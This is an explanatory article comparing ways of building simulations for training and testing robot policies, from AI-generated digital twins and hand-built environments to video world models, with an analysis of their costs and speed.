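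It is also hard to tell from the block's final position when the push went wrong, whereas a bag that lands 39 centimetres short needs more speed. To push the block reliably, the robot has to watch it and adjust continuously, which a fixed motion found by search doesn't allow. The robot needs a policy trained on a simulated block that turns and slides much like the real one.

### Domain randomization

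In domain randomization, software might choose a new friction value, object mass, motor delay, camera position and light level for each practice attempt. Training then favours the policy with the best average score across these versions of the simulation.

Randomization does little for a fixed throw. If the real arm can be up to 3% faster or slower than the simulated one, a four-metre throw can land up to 24 centimetres short or long. Even with the best choice of speed, the throw would then hit the hole only about 31% of the time, assuming every error in that range is equally likely. Randomization could lead the search toward 45 degrees, where errors in angle matter least, but no angle makes the distance less sensitive to speed.

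Varying the conditions in simulation helps more when a policy can detect a difference and respond to it. For example, a policy that has practised with both slippery and rough cups can learn to tighten its grip when a cup starts to slide.

Dan and colleagues measured the effect of varying the camera position. A policy that trained only on side views scored 83.3% from the side and 23.3% from the front. When they added front views, the scores rose to 96.7% and 80.0%. From a position neither policy had trained on, the score rose from 33.3% to 53.5%. The extra views came from the simulation, so nobody had to record more demonstrations.

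Digital cousins do something similar for shapes. In the SimFoundry tests, adding nine cousin pots raised the two-armed robot's success rate with unfamiliar real pots from 14% to 64%. Ranawaka and colleagues kept the total at 1,000 demonstrations, so the gain came from variety, not more data. More cousins did not always help. On the trash task, the real robot's success rate rose from 0% with no cousins to 9% with one and 45% with three, then fell to 28% with nine.

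Varying the simulation's physical properties makes training longer and sometimes makes the policy more cautious. If a robot grips every cup hard enough to hold the slipperiest one, it may crush a paper cup. Someone also has to choose the range for each property. If a simulated pedal's stiffness varies between 200 and 1,000 newtons per metre, the policy gets no practice with a real spring of 2,000.

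### Correcting on the real robot

Correction on the real robot avoids guessing a range, but it takes robot time, and someone usually has to reset the objects. The robot also has to be able to fail safely. A missed beanbag does no harm, but pulling a drawer in the wrong direction may break it.

X-Sim's correction uses ten real attempts, including failures. Software replays the same arm movements in simulation, which gives pairs of real and simulated images of the same moment. Further training adjusts the policy's image-processing network so that the two images in a pair produce similar internal values, while images of different moments produce different ones. Dan and colleagues found that this increased task progress by an average of 8%, and by 13% for inserting the mug. The correction addresses the simulation's appearance but not its physics, for which X-Sim used default values.

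People can also train the policy on real demonstrations together with the simulated ones. The table shows real success rates for π0.5 on the one-armed robot in the SimFoundry experiments. The policies in the middle column each trained on 50 real demonstrations.

| Task | Simulated data only | Real data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishes | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a marker in a drawer | 20% | 60% | 92% |
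| Throw away trash | 20% | 48% | 96% |

On the two harder tasks, real demonstrations were more useful than simulated ones, but combining them worked far better than using either alone. Google's tabletop result fits this pattern, since that robot already had a working policy before the simulated episodes improved it. However, recording real demonstrations takes considerable human work. Dan and colleagues needed about a minute for each one, so 50 would take nearly an hour per task.

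*Agentic RSR* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had a language model make the corrections, so it is the closest of these systems to Google's cornhole set-up. The system starts from a video of the workspace, a task description and an existing model of the robot. Claude Opus 5.5 builds the scene, and GPT-6 Astra writes the program that controls the arm.

GPT-6 Astra develops the program in three stages. In the first, the program can read each object's exact position. In the second, it has to find them with simulated cameras. The third adds random changes to the objects' positions, the camera and the arm's movements. When the program moves to the real robot, GPT-6 Astra also receives notes on what worked in simulation. After a failure, GPT-6 Astra can check new images and decide whether to continue, retry or use a different step.

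Li and colleagues tried 18 tasks on two robots. Ten succeeded in simulation, and eight of those also succeeded on a real robot, which is 44% of the 18. The 80% in the abstract is the share of the ten simulated successes that carried over to a real robot. With only ten tasks, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Instruct2Act, an older method that also writes programs, completed five of the 18 tasks on a real robot.

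Eight tasks failed even though all 18 simulated scenes had passed a visual check. The score also counts each task only once, so it doesn't measure how often the robot could repeat a success. Li and colleagues acknowledge that waiting for the language model limits how well the system can respond when contact changes quickly. Argon would face the same delay if it tried to guide a push while the block was turning.

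### Predicting which policy will do best

A simulation that is too inaccurate for training may still rank policies correctly. Ranawaka and colleagues ran three to five policies on each of seven tasks, with 25 real trials per policy, and compared the results with success rates in SimFoundry's scenes. The correlation between real and simulated success averaged 0.911.

Only three policies were compared on three of the tasks. Three pairs of unrelated numbers have a correlation above 0.9 about 14% of the time, so a high correlation on one of these tasks is weak evidence. But the correlation was at least 0.81 on all seven tasks, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

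The success rates themselves matched on some tasks but not on others. The table averages the published rates for two groups of tasks.

| Tasks and policies | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| Four simpler tasks, with policies as released | 49% | 47% |
| Three multi-step tasks, with policies trained further on real demonstrations | 50% | 14% |

In the second group, one policy stacked the dishes in every real trial but in only 34% of simulated trials. A team relying on the simulated rate might have discarded it. The gap could come from the longer tasks or the extra training, which may have made the policies more sensitive to small differences between real and simulated images.

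Ranawaka and colleagues also measured ranking mistakes. For each policy, they took the policies that the simulation ranked in the wrong order relative to it and found the largest difference in real success rate. The average of these differences was 0.018, or about two percentage points. On the trash task, for example, two policies scored zero in simulation, although one succeeded 20% of the time in reality.

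World Labs also reports that the simulation ranked versions of a policy in the same order as real tests. The comparison used 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones for each version. The task was to pass a cube from one robot arm to the other, and in half of the trials the cube started outside the area covered by training. World Labs argues that a simulation only has to lead to the same decisions as real tests, even if the success rates differ. But with 50 real trials in each half, a measured success rate of 80% could be off by about 11 points either way, which makes it hard to rank policies of similar quality even on the real robot.

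In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used simulation only for evaluation. They turned recordings from three robot datasets into about 100 scenes and tested four VLAs in them. Gemini scored the robots' progress from shuffled video frames, so that it couldn't simply give later frames higher scores. Online workers also chose the better attempt from pairs of videos, providing more than 7,000 preferences.

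The researchers turned those preferences into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a strength θ and sets the probability that policy i beats policy j to θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ). A policy with twice another's strength should win two comparisons out of three. The human ranking broadly agreed with Gemini's scores, but both were based on simulated videos.

Jangir and colleagues checked the simulation against a real robot on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both settings and a third failed in both. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if each real result had been a coin toss, all three would still have matched the simulation one time in eight. The system saves people from resetting a real robot thousands of times, but they still have to watch the videos. It also doesn't produce a policy that a robot can use.

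### Short tasks and rigid objects

Policies trained only in simulation succeed most often on short tasks with rigid objects. Success rates exceeded 95% on at least one robot for the pot-on-stove and dish-stacking tasks, but never got above 45% for the drawer and bin tasks. X-Sim handles only rigid objects. A cornhole throw also fits this pattern because the robot has to control the bag only until it lets go.

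Length can't fully explain the difference, because Ranawaka and colleagues divide both stacking dishes and storing a marker into four steps. If the steps were equally difficult and independent, a 96% success rate would mean that the robot completed each one 99% of the time, and a 20% rate would mean 67%. The drawer seems to be the main obstacle. When they trained π0.5 on real demonstrations and started it with the drawer open, it almost always finished the task. Prior ability also matters, because π0.5 could stack dishes about half the time before any simulated practice.

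Success in simulation may not carry over to the real robot, even with rigid objects. The two-armed robot stacked dishes 92% of the time in simulation but only 43% of the time in reality. Tasks with drawers and bins succeeded more than 90% of the time once real demonstrations were added.

The main evidence that simulation alone can work for soft objects comes from World Labs. In July 2026, it published results for five tasks that robots performed for an hour each without intervention. Two of the tasks were plugging and unplugging cables and routing a power cord around a refrigerator. The other three involved moving test tubes and picking single markers or pencils from a pile. World Labs says the policies used no real training data, although people still had to record the robot, the objects and demonstrations of the task to build each simulation.

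Plugging in a cable is a difficult test because it involves both a soft object and prolonged contact. Jangir and colleagues say that current simulators still struggle to reproduce inserting a charger into a socket. World Labs doesn't give a success rate or the number of attempts. If each attempt took two minutes, an hour without a failure would mean 30 successes, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%. At 30 seconds per attempt, it would mean 120 successes and a failure rate of probably less than 2.5%. Either would be a strong result for a cable, unless World Labs chose the hour from many less successful ones.

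## Comparison with hand-built simulators and video world models

World Labs' simulations started from recordings of real workplaces. Engineers who build a simulated task by hand usually start from a description of the task and a folder of 3D models, so the result doesn't match any particular place.

### Building a task by hand

Suppose an engineer wants a simulated robot to put a mug in a kitchen cupboard. The work has seven parts:

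1. Model the mug and the cupboard in a 3D program, or buy them ready-made.
2. Separate the cupboard door from the frame and add a hinge with limits.
3. Build simpler shapes for contact. A ring of a dozen thin boxes with a disc underneath can stand in for the mug.
4. Set the masses, friction and damping.
5. Write a reset that puts everything back for the next attempt.
6. Write the test of success.
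7. Run the task, watch what goes wrong and adjust.

A policy needs practice from varied starting positions, so the reset code places objects at random. If the centres of two eight-centimetre mugs can fall anywhere in a 40-centimetre square, the mugs overlap about one time in ten. The physics engine then computes a huge contact force and the mugs fly apart, so the code has to detect overlaps and try again. The success test also has to check that the hand has let go. Otherwise, a robot that reaches into the cupboard and keeps holding the mug will pass.

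Lorica (2026) notes in *I changed my mind about world models* that building a simulation that captures whatever determines success is labour intensive. Making simulated images match real ones adds to this work and can take months and a lot of expertise, according to *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin, Du and colleagues, 2025).

*RoboCasa* (2024), a large example of this kind of work, is a set of simulated kitchens for training household robots. It has thousands of 3D objects in more than 150 categories, dozens of pieces of furniture and appliances that a robot can operate, and 100 tasks. Its builders used generative models to make some of the objects and surface textures, and language models to help design the longer tasks. According to The Decoder's *robocasa is the ai powered training ground for your future household robot*, researchers at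 the University of Texas at Austin and Nvidia built it on a framework that uses MuJoCo, so RoboCasa's kitchens and Argon's pedal bin depend on the same engine.

The RoboCasa code keeps objects, fixtures and kitchen layouts in separate folders, so a programmer can write the code for a drawer once and use it in every kitchen. Separate parts can also be combined to make many kitchens. Fifty layouts in fifty styles, for example, would give 2,500 kitchens, the number in the project's successor, *RoboCasa365*. That version has 365 tasks, about 65 of which need only a single skill, such as opening a door, according to Hugging Face's *RoboCasa365*. It also includes more than 600 hours of human demonstrations and another 1,600 hours generated by software.

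### Proc4Gem

Google has a hand-designed counterpart to Real2Sim. In *PROC4GEM* (March 2025), Lin, Humplik and colleagues trained a Gemini model entirely on simulated data, then used it to control a real four-legged robot called Barkour. The robot had to push a trolley with its body to whichever piece of furniture a person named.

The researchers started with thousands of 3D models, mostly furniture, and wrote a procedure for arranging them. For each room, the software chose areas, such as a dining area, then the kinds of furniture for each area, then particular pieces. MuJoCo simulated the motion and Unity, a video game engine, produced realistic images. Gemini's part in building the rooms was to write five descriptions of each object, from brief to detailed, which later served as instructions.

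As in X-Sim, a policy that could read every object's exact position first learned the task by reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues then trained Gemini to imitate hundreds of thousands of the policy's successful episodes from camera images and an instruction. On the real robot, Gemini chose a walking speed and direction twice a second, and a separate controller moved the legs.

To test the result, the researchers furnished a real living room and built a simulated replica from scans of the furniture. They also trained versions of the policies with those scans added to the training furniture. The table gives success rates in the replica for Gemini and for SPOC, an existing network design trained on the same data.

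| Training furniture | SPOC | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Library only | 59.6% | 53.0% |
| Library and scans of the test room's furniture | 62.1% | 70.0% |

Each figure comes from 10,000 simulated trials, so chance explains little of the differences. The scans raised Gemini's success rate by 17 points, which suggests that matching the simulation to a particular place can help even when a policy has practised with thousands of other objects. But SPOC gained only 2.5 points, so the benefit depends heavily on the policy. On the real robot, Lin and colleagues tested only the versions trained without scans, so they didn't measure whether the 17-point gain would carry over to it.

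SPOC had done better than Gemini in the replica, but in those real tests Gemini was well ahead on the harder set-ups, in which the robot began facing away from its target. When the researchers brought in a toy giraffe 1.5 metres tall, Gemini pushed the trolley to it in seven of ten trials and SPOC in none. Part of the reversal may come from the choice of tests, since the living-room trials covered only three targets from three starting arrangements each. Even so, anyone who had used the replica to choose between the two policies would have picked the wrong one for this robot, although the room had been carefully scanned.

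In Proc4Gem, Gemini was the policy and people designed the training rooms, whereas in Real2Sim, Argon builds the training scene. The two approaches could be combined, with Argon rebuilding the customer's living room and a method like Proc4Gem's supplying thousands of other rooms.

### What people still supply

Argon replaces only part of a hand-built simulator. It writes scenes for MuJoCo, a hand-written physics engine that dates from 2012. If MuJoCo's soft contacts let a beanbag creep down a board, Argon can adjust the settings, but the simulation still uses MuJoCo's hand-written method for computing contact.

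People probably supplied the robot models for Spot and Apollo 2 too. Rao describes Argon building the twin of the bin, not of Spot, and researchers in comparable projects used existing models. Proc4Gem, for example, used the Barkour model from MuJoCo Menagerie, a public collection that also includes Spot and an earlier version of Apollo.

A fair comparison therefore sets a hand-built scene against a generated one, with the same engine and robot underneath.

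### People and agents using the same toolkit

*RoboSimStudio* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes something close to that comparison possible. It is a toolkit in which people and coding agents can build and adjust the same simulation. A person drags objects around in a browser and changes stiffness or friction with sliders. An agent edits the same values in code and gets back a text record of contacts, slips and progress toward the goal. The toolkit combines several physics engines, so one can simulate the robot arm's motion while another simulates the bending of a sponge in its grip.

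People used the toolkit to build 18 tasks, including plugging in a USB-C connector, pressing a curved leaf flat and polishing a plastic strip. They ran each task in simulation and adjusted it by eye until it looked like the real behaviour. For tasks where looking isn't enough, an operator can steer the simulated robot with a small arm whose motors push back on contact, to feel whether the friction is right.

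Two AI agents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each built a simulation of one task, in which a robot arm holds a bar while another wipes a marker stripe off it with a sponge. Each agent received a smartphone video, with no camera calibration or design files, and produced a working simulation in about an hour; one took 56 minutes. Chen and colleagues give no build times for the 18 human-built tasks, so their work doesn't show how much faster the agents were. The agents also had a head start, because RoboSimStudio already contained the robots, the material models and the links between engines.

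After the agents built the scene, software varied the sponge's stiffness and generated 30 layouts. A separate system revised the program that controlled the arms. Over 14 rounds, the share of the stripe wiped off in simulation rose from 0% to 100%. The program then completed the task on the real robot, though Chen and colleagues don't report a success rate.

In one real attempt, the sponge pushed the bar's support out of place and lost contact. The agent had fixed the simulated support to the world, like the board in the cornhole file. After receiving a video and a description of the failure, the agent made the bar and its supports free to move, and the new simulation reproduced the tipping. A person building the scene could easily have made the same mistake, since fixing a support is a sensible shortcut when nothing pushes it. Comparing the original video with the original simulation would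 not have revealed the mistake if the support stayed still in the video.

Chen and colleagues judged mostly by eye how well simulation matched reality, for both people and agents. They mention Argon among the models that can rebuild realistic-looking scenes, but warn that such scenes may not simulate contact accurately.

### Where each approach works better

The table compares a mature hand-built environment, such as RoboCasa, with a twin that an agent generates from a recording.

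| | Hand-built simulator | Generated twin |
|---|---|---|
| Match to one site | Poor unless someone measures the site | Good, though objects can be several centimetres out |
| Physical accuracy | Good where experts have measured the parts | Fair for rigid objects, but often a guess for mass and stiffness |
| Variety | Up to thousands of rooms and objects | One scene, unless software adds variations |
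| Reuse | High, since many teams can use the same tasks | Low once the site changes |
| Repeatability | Every team runs the same files | Exact if the team saves the files, but a second build will differ |
| Finding errors | Many users can find and report faults | Few people read the code, but the agent can check it against a recording |
| Labour | High at the start, then spread over all users | Low for each scene, but every scene needs checking |

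Hand-built environments are better for shared benchmarks because they are more repeatable. A policy that succeeds 70% of the time in one laboratory's generated kitchen isn't necessarily better than a policy that succeeds 60% of the time in another's, because the second kitchen may be harder. RoboCasa365 gives both laboratories the same kitchens. They could also share one generated twin, but somebody would have to check it, document it and keep it working as the engine changes, which is much of the work a hand-built benchmark requires.

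Robot models are worth building carefully by hand for a similar reason. A wrong motor limit in the robot's model file affects every task that uses the file, while a wrong friction value for a mug spoils only one task. It makes sense for people who can measure the real robot to get that file right once.

Difficult contact often requires knowledge that a video doesn't contain. A USB-C plug fits its socket with less than a millimetre to spare, while the best coding agents in the Video2World tests made shape errors of around a centimetre. An engineer would use the published dimensions of the connector, and an agent should do the same. Polishing needs an equation that ordinary engines leave out. The people who built the RoboSimStudio task used Preston's equation, which says that the depth of material removed per second is proportional to pressure times sliding speed:

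depth removed per second = k × pressure × speed

The constant k depends on the materials. Doubling the pressure halves the time needed. MuJoCo on its own would let the tool slide over the strip forever without removing any material. An agent could add the equation if it recognised that the task needed it.

Generated twins have the advantage when the place is unusual or keeps changing. RoboCasa has 2,500 kitchens, but none of them is the kitchen where a customer's robot will work, and no company would pay an engineer to model a cornhole board for a one-afternoon demonstration. If a shop moves its shelves every week, a hand-built copy would be out of date almost as soon as it was finished. In such places, a twin with a few errors is better than an accurate simulation of somewhere else, as long as the robot can correct for the errors.

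### Testing robots inside generated video

Video world models don't require building a scene. Choromanski and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that physics simulators have three weaknesses: someone has to find or make every object, soft objects and people are hard to simulate, and the images look wrong. They fine-tuned Veo 2, Google's video generator, on recordings of robots to predict future images from the current camera images and a planned series of arm positions. It generates four camera views together in one tiled image, which helps keep them consistent. The policy uses the generated images to choose its next movements, Veo generates the result, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds.

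The researchers tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on a two-armed robot. They ran the same 80 combinations of scene and instruction on the real robot and in Veo, with some instructions misspelled or in another language. They ran more than 1,600 real trials, including later tests with altered scenes. People watched the videos and marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

Veo ranked the policies accurately but predicted success rates that were consistently too low, possibly because faults in the video spoil some attempts that would have succeeded. If that happened to a quarter of them, a policy with a real success rate of 80% would score 60%, and one with 40% would score 30%. The ranking would stay the same, but the gap would shrink from 40 points to 30, so it would take more trials to tell similar policies apart.

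Generated video is particularly useful for tests that would be awkward to build. Choromanski and colleagues used an image editor to add coloured cloths, soft toys and unfamiliar objects to pictures of the robot's table, then recreated the scenes with real objects to check Veo's predictions. For the strongest policy, Veo correctly predicted that an unfamiliar target object would reduce success the most, a new background less, and extra toys the least. The correlation between predicted and real success across the four kinds of change tested was 0.86. Four pairs of unrelated numbers would have a higher correlation about 7% of the time, so this is moderate evidence. The videos also showed why the policy failed. It reached for a familiar banana when instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl.

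The researchers looked for dangerous behaviour in the same way. In one generated scene, the robot touched a person's hand after being told to grab a red block quickly. In another, it closed a laptop while a pair of scissors lay on it. The robot did both again when the researchers set up the scenes with real props. The video generator needed only an edited picture for each scene, whereas a physics simulator would have needed a model of the hand or the laptop.

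Veo's most serious fault for robotics is that objects sometimes appear from nowhere while the gripper is touching something else. Contact with small objects is especially unreliable, and Choromanski and colleagues describe generating episodes of a minute or more as an unsolved problem. If a generated scene had a 1% chance of an important fault in each second, 92% of eight-second episodes would be free of such faults, but only 55% of one-minute episodes and almost no ten-minute episodes would be.

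These faults matter more for training than for testing, because reinforcement learning can exploit them. If covering a spoon with the gripper sometimes makes a second spoon appear, a policy rewarded for collecting spoons may learn to cover them.

### Gemini Omni and Genie 4

Argon's Scrabble demonstration in Gemini Omni had a different purpose. Argon described the hands' movements with exact times, looked at selected frames of the resulting video, and revised the next description. The prompt that Rao published includes instructions for Argon to break each motion into simple moves in one direction and to state which parts of the table become empty after a tile moves. The second instruction is probably there because Omni might otherwise draw the tile in both its old and new positions. A MuJoCo scene stores one position for each tile, so the number of tiles stays the same.

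The demonstration also produced video of hands moving, not a list of joint angles. Before a robot could use it, another system would have to work out the movements from the video, much as Argon did with the video of the person throwing beanbags.

Google released Genie 4, a world model that generates scenes a person can move through, on October 27, 2026. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes an early robotics experiment in which Argon plans a task in steps and passes them to Genie as captions while the scene runs. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the scene shows a humanoid playing checkers. Google DeepMind calls this "an infinite playground for robotics simulations", but the limitations it lists would rule out Genie for most uses of a digital twin. Genie can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, objects can change over time, and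 a session lasts about a minute.

Captions are also a coarse form of control. A caption like "Move the piece forward" doesn't specify how hard the fingers should squeeze, so a policy can't learn that from the scene. The robot version of Veo is closer to a simulator because it takes arm positions as input. The Interactive World Simulator is too, because it also responds to a robot's actions.

Popular AI argues that plausible motion is a weaker standard than accurate motion. A generated watermelon may burst convincingly even if its mass and the force of the impact change between runs. A conventional game engine stores the state of a locked door, so the door stays locked when the player leaves the room. Viewers of Google's Genie footage reported that a castle tower changed from square to round. Popular AI suggests repeatable tests, such as putting an object behind a wall, walking away and coming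 back to look for it. MuJoCo passes that test automatically, though it can still have the wrong mass for the object.

### Should robots learn in conventional physics?

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (November 2026), the researcher Kyle Vedder says he thinks conventional engines will prevail. He expects robot models to develop as language models did, first by imitation and then through reinforcement learning. He is highly confident that the reinforcement learning for robots will use what he calls "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", in which the scene comes from reality and the physics from an explicit engine.

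Vedder's argument begins with the weaknesses of imitation. A model that only watches can mistake correlation for causation. Suppose that in every recording an operator holds the can over the bin just as the lid finishes opening. A policy could learn to let go whenever its hand is over the bin, even if the lid is shut. Reinforcement learning scores the whole attempt, so cans that bounce off the lid earn no reward and the policy has to learn to check that the lid is open. The alternative is for people to watch the robot, correct its mistakes and add the corrections to the training data. Vedder considers doing this for every new task untenable.

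Simulators with explicit physics suit robot training partly because a few lines of code can score each attempt from the positions of the objects. With generated video, a person or another model has to judge the outcome from the images, as people did for Veo.

The comparison with language models is weaker than it looks, because a robot in simulation practises on an approximation. A model practising programming runs its code on a real computer, so a program that passes a good test really works. In the SimFoundry tests, the two-armed robot almost always completed the trash task in its simulated twin but never in reality. Vedder's approach depends on closing such gaps. Better reinforcement learning alone won't close this one, because the robot's policy already completes the simulated task almost every time.

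The essay *learned sims*, by contrast, predicts that traditional simulators will reach a limit, as computer vision did before deep learning, when engineers wrote object-recognition rules by hand. Its examples are an egg that cracks, pours out and sizzles in a pan, and a brush that drags wet paint across a wall. A companion piece, *robot future*, adds that experts spent years reducing the physical world to equations for traditional simulators, and that training a robot with these simulators takes an extreme amount of human effort.

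If a coding agent can build the sponge task in an hour, people no longer have to write every scene themselves, which weakens the argument that hand-built simulators take too much work. Someone still has to extend the engine when a task needs new physics. Learned simulators also take preparation. Veo needed a large collection of robot recordings before it could respond to arm movements, whereas a physics engine can simulate a new robot as soon as someone writes a file describing it.

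An egg is hard to simulate in a conventional engine, which would need rules for a breaking shell, a thick liquid and the effect of heat, and the values for each would be hard to measure. Stacking plates needs none of these rules, but a household robot will also encounter eggs and paint. A learned simulator can also improve as its builders add more video, whereas a hand-built simulator such as MuJoCo needs a programmer to change it.

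The two sides disagree more about the long run than about the next few years. *robot future* concedes that built-in structure is useful for now and says that it's hard to predict when fully learned simulators will overtake it. The evidence so far supports using conventional physics to train on rigid objects and generated video to quickly test many different situations. Some systems already combine the two. In EmbodieDreamer, a physics engine computes where the objects go and a video model makes the images look real. This keeps objects from appearing or vanishing in the underlying scene, but it doesn't make a breaking egg easier to simulate, because the engine still has to compute how it breaks.

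## What changes in the cost and speed of robot training

何 reports that with Argon a robot can learn a complex skill in a few hours, whereas building a simulation by hand traditionally takes weeks. This is the boldest claim about Real2Sim, and it is also based on the complaint that simulators take too much human effort.

何 doesn't say who made the comparison or which projects took weeks. Google's closest wording, on a Google Cloud page, is "compressing weeks of testing into days". That slogan refers to simulation in general and compares simulated tests with physical ones, not generated scenes with hand-built ones. A week before 何's report, Antipov noted that Google had published no cost or speed comparison with conventional methods.

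The claim also compares two different things. The hours cover learning a whole skill, but the weeks cover only the modelling, and a conventional project needs training and testing on top of that. For a saving of this size to be typical, four premises have to hold:

1. Building scenes is a large share of the work.
2. A model can build them for much less than an engineer.
3. Skills learned in such scenes work on real robots.
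4. Checking, computing and robot time don't use up the saving.

### How much of the work is scene building

Speeding up one part of a project speeds up the whole by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of time spent building the scene, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. This is Amdahl's law.

| Share spent on the scene | Scene 5 times faster | 20 times faster | Instant |
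|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Half | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Nine tenths | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |

Going from three 40-hour weeks to six hours is a 20-fold speed-up. For faster scene building alone to achieve this, scene building must have taken at least 95% of the original time, and at exactly 95% it would have to become instant.

The share of the work that goes into building scenes varies a lot between projects. It was probably high for cornhole, because the robot's model almost certainly existed already and the task needed only one motion. It is close to zero for teaching a humanoid to walk or dance, which takes little more than a robot model and a floor. *SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system of this kind, SONIC, which trained for seven days on 128 graphics chips. Building scenes faster would have saved SONIC almost nothing.

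Household tasks fall in between. *Real2Render2Real* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) says that making objects that don't overlap and tuning how they behave on contact takes a lot of labour. But training can also take days. RialTo, a 2024 system whose users scanned a room and added the joints themselves, needed up to three days of computing for each policy. If scanning and editing had added one day to three days of training, they would have taken a quarter of the total time, and doing them 20 times faster would have made the whole project only 1.3 times faster.

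Nobody has to attend the computer during those three days, however, so scene building might account for nine tenths of the project's working hours. The same improvement would then cut the labour almost sevenfold. Generated scenes may therefore reduce the cost of training more than the elapsed time.

### What a generated scene costs

Google charges for Argon by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. The price rose on December 1 to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026).

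A coding agent uses far more input tokens than output tokens because each call to the model resends the scene file, earlier results and rendered images. Suppose that building a scene takes 300 calls of 100,000 input tokens each and produces 2 million output tokens in total. The 30 million input tokens would cost $120 and the output $40, for a total of $160.

Most of the input in each call repeats the previous call, and Google gives a 95% discount on repeated input that it has cached (stored). Google kept this discount when it raised prices, and cached input now costs $0.20 per million tokens. If 90% of the input in the example is cached, those 27 million tokens cost $5.40 and the other 3 million cost $12. With the output, the total is about $57.

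This estimate probably overstates the work involved. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* gives an average cost of $1.99 per task on a general benchmark at the introductory rates. The hypothetical job would cost $80 at those rates without caching, or 40 times as much. A twin that needs hundreds of renderings could well take longer than a typical benchmark task, but it would have to take far longer for the token bill to matter.

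At an assumed $100 an hour, 34 minutes of an engineer's time costs $57 and three weeks costs $12,000. If only one generated scene in four is usable, roughly the success rate of the best agent in Video2World, a usable scene takes about four attempts, which cost $640 without caching. The saving would still be large if the engineer needed only two days to build the scene by hand.

The time a model saves is harder to establish. The two agents that used RoboSimStudio each took about an hour, and SimFoundry took about five minutes per object plus a few minutes of correction, but neither project timed an engineer on the same scene. The "weeks" in 何's report are equally hard to interpret, because simulating a table with three boxes is a very different job from simulating a kitchen with working appliances.

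An engineer without Argon can use SimFoundry, a 3D scanner or another company's coding agent instead of working entirely by hand. Argon's advantage over these tools may be its range more than its speed, since one model can rebuild the scene, write the test of success and plan the robot's movements.

### When the skill fails on the real robot

Generating a scene quickly saves little time if the skill learned in it doesn't work and the team has to start again. Suppose a conventional project takes 100 hours, 90 of them spent on the scene, and a generated scene cuts the total to 14.5 hours. If the generated version always works, the team finishes 6.9 times faster. If it works 80% of the time and the team uses the 100-hour method when it fails, the average project takes 34.5 hours, and the speed-up falls to 2.9 times. At the 44% success rate that Li and colleagues achieved across their 18 tasks,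 the speed-up is only 1.4 times.

That calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that a failed attempt produces nothing useful. In the SimFoundry experiments, adding 50 real demonstrations, or about an hour of recording, fixed most of the failures at the drawer and bin tasks. If that usually works, the fallback takes a few hours and most of the saving remains.

Users also differ in what they count as working. The 75% that Google's tabletop robot reached may be enough for a laboratory but not for a factory.

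### Computing, robot time and checking

Computing is the easiest remaining cost to reduce. Google Cloud advertises MuJoCo-Warp, a simulator that Google DeepMind and NVIDIA developed, as up to 100 times faster on graphics chips. At 100 times the speed, a simulation that takes an hour to run would take 36 seconds.

SuperMimic runs on MuJoCo-Warp and also needs less practice. It trains a humanoid to copy recorded human movements by repeating three steps:

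1. The current policy moves the simulated robot, and the software records what happens.
2. A neural network learns from these records to predict the robot's next state from its present state and action.
3. The policy practises inside the network for 32 time steps at a stretch, and the software calculates how a small change in each action would change the score.

The usual method estimates which actions helped by comparing many noisy attempts. SuperMimic can calculate this directly because its network, unlike most physics engines, is smooth enough to differentiate. The network also runs more than ten times faster than the simulator.

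Liao and colleagues report that SuperMimic outperformed SONIC after three hours of training on one H100 graphics chip, while SONIC's training took about 21,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, computing costs fall from $43,000 to $6. SuperMimic failed on 25 of 129,514 test movements, compared with 179 for SONIC. It also worked on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1.

The comparison somewhat overstates SuperMimic's advantage, because SONIC used a different chip and 2.3 times as much recorded motion. An H100 is up to 5.5 times as fast for some calculations. Dividing by both factors still leaves SONIC using more than 500 times as much computing as SuperMimic. *∇Mimic* (2026) describes one run of a public reproduction that reached a score of 0.789 in 2.88 hours on another chip. The test used its own scoring method, so it is better evidence for the short training time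 than for the exact quality of the result.

Tasks with objects will usually take longer to train. A robot copying a movement gets a score at every moment, whereas one putting a cup in a bin may get none until the cup is inside. Training also takes longer if the policy works from camera images, because the computer has to render them. SuperMimic shows that the computing needed for training does not have to cancel out the saving, at least for whole-body movement, but it did not train a policy in a scene that a model had built from video.

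Time on the real robot is harder to cut. Comparing each new scene with reality, as World Labs does, takes some robot time before training starts, and the finished skill then has to be tested on the robot too. The table shows how many successes in a row it takes to make a given failure rate implausible at the usual 5% threshold.

| To rule out a failure rate of | Successes in a row | Robot time at two minutes each |
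|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 1 hour |
| 1% or more | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 100 hours |

A robot trained on real demonstrations needs the same real-world tests, so they aren't an extra cost of using generated scenes. They still limit how fast a project can go. A team that needs a failure rate below 1% can't finish testing in six hours on one robot, however quickly it trained the policy. Jangir and colleagues moved their tests into simulation because real tests are hard to reproduce and unsafe at scale. But simulated success rates can differ too much from real ones for simulation to replace the final test on a real robot.

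Someone also has to check the generated scene to find out which values, such as a spring's stiffness, were guesses. An engineer who had built the bin by hand would already know. The invented budget below, given in working hours, includes this check.

| Stage | Hand-built scene | Generated scene |
|---|---|---|
| Build the scene | 80 | 4 |
| Check it against the real one | 6 | 12 |
| Set up the training | 16 | 16 |
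| Test and correct on the robot | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 120 | 52 |

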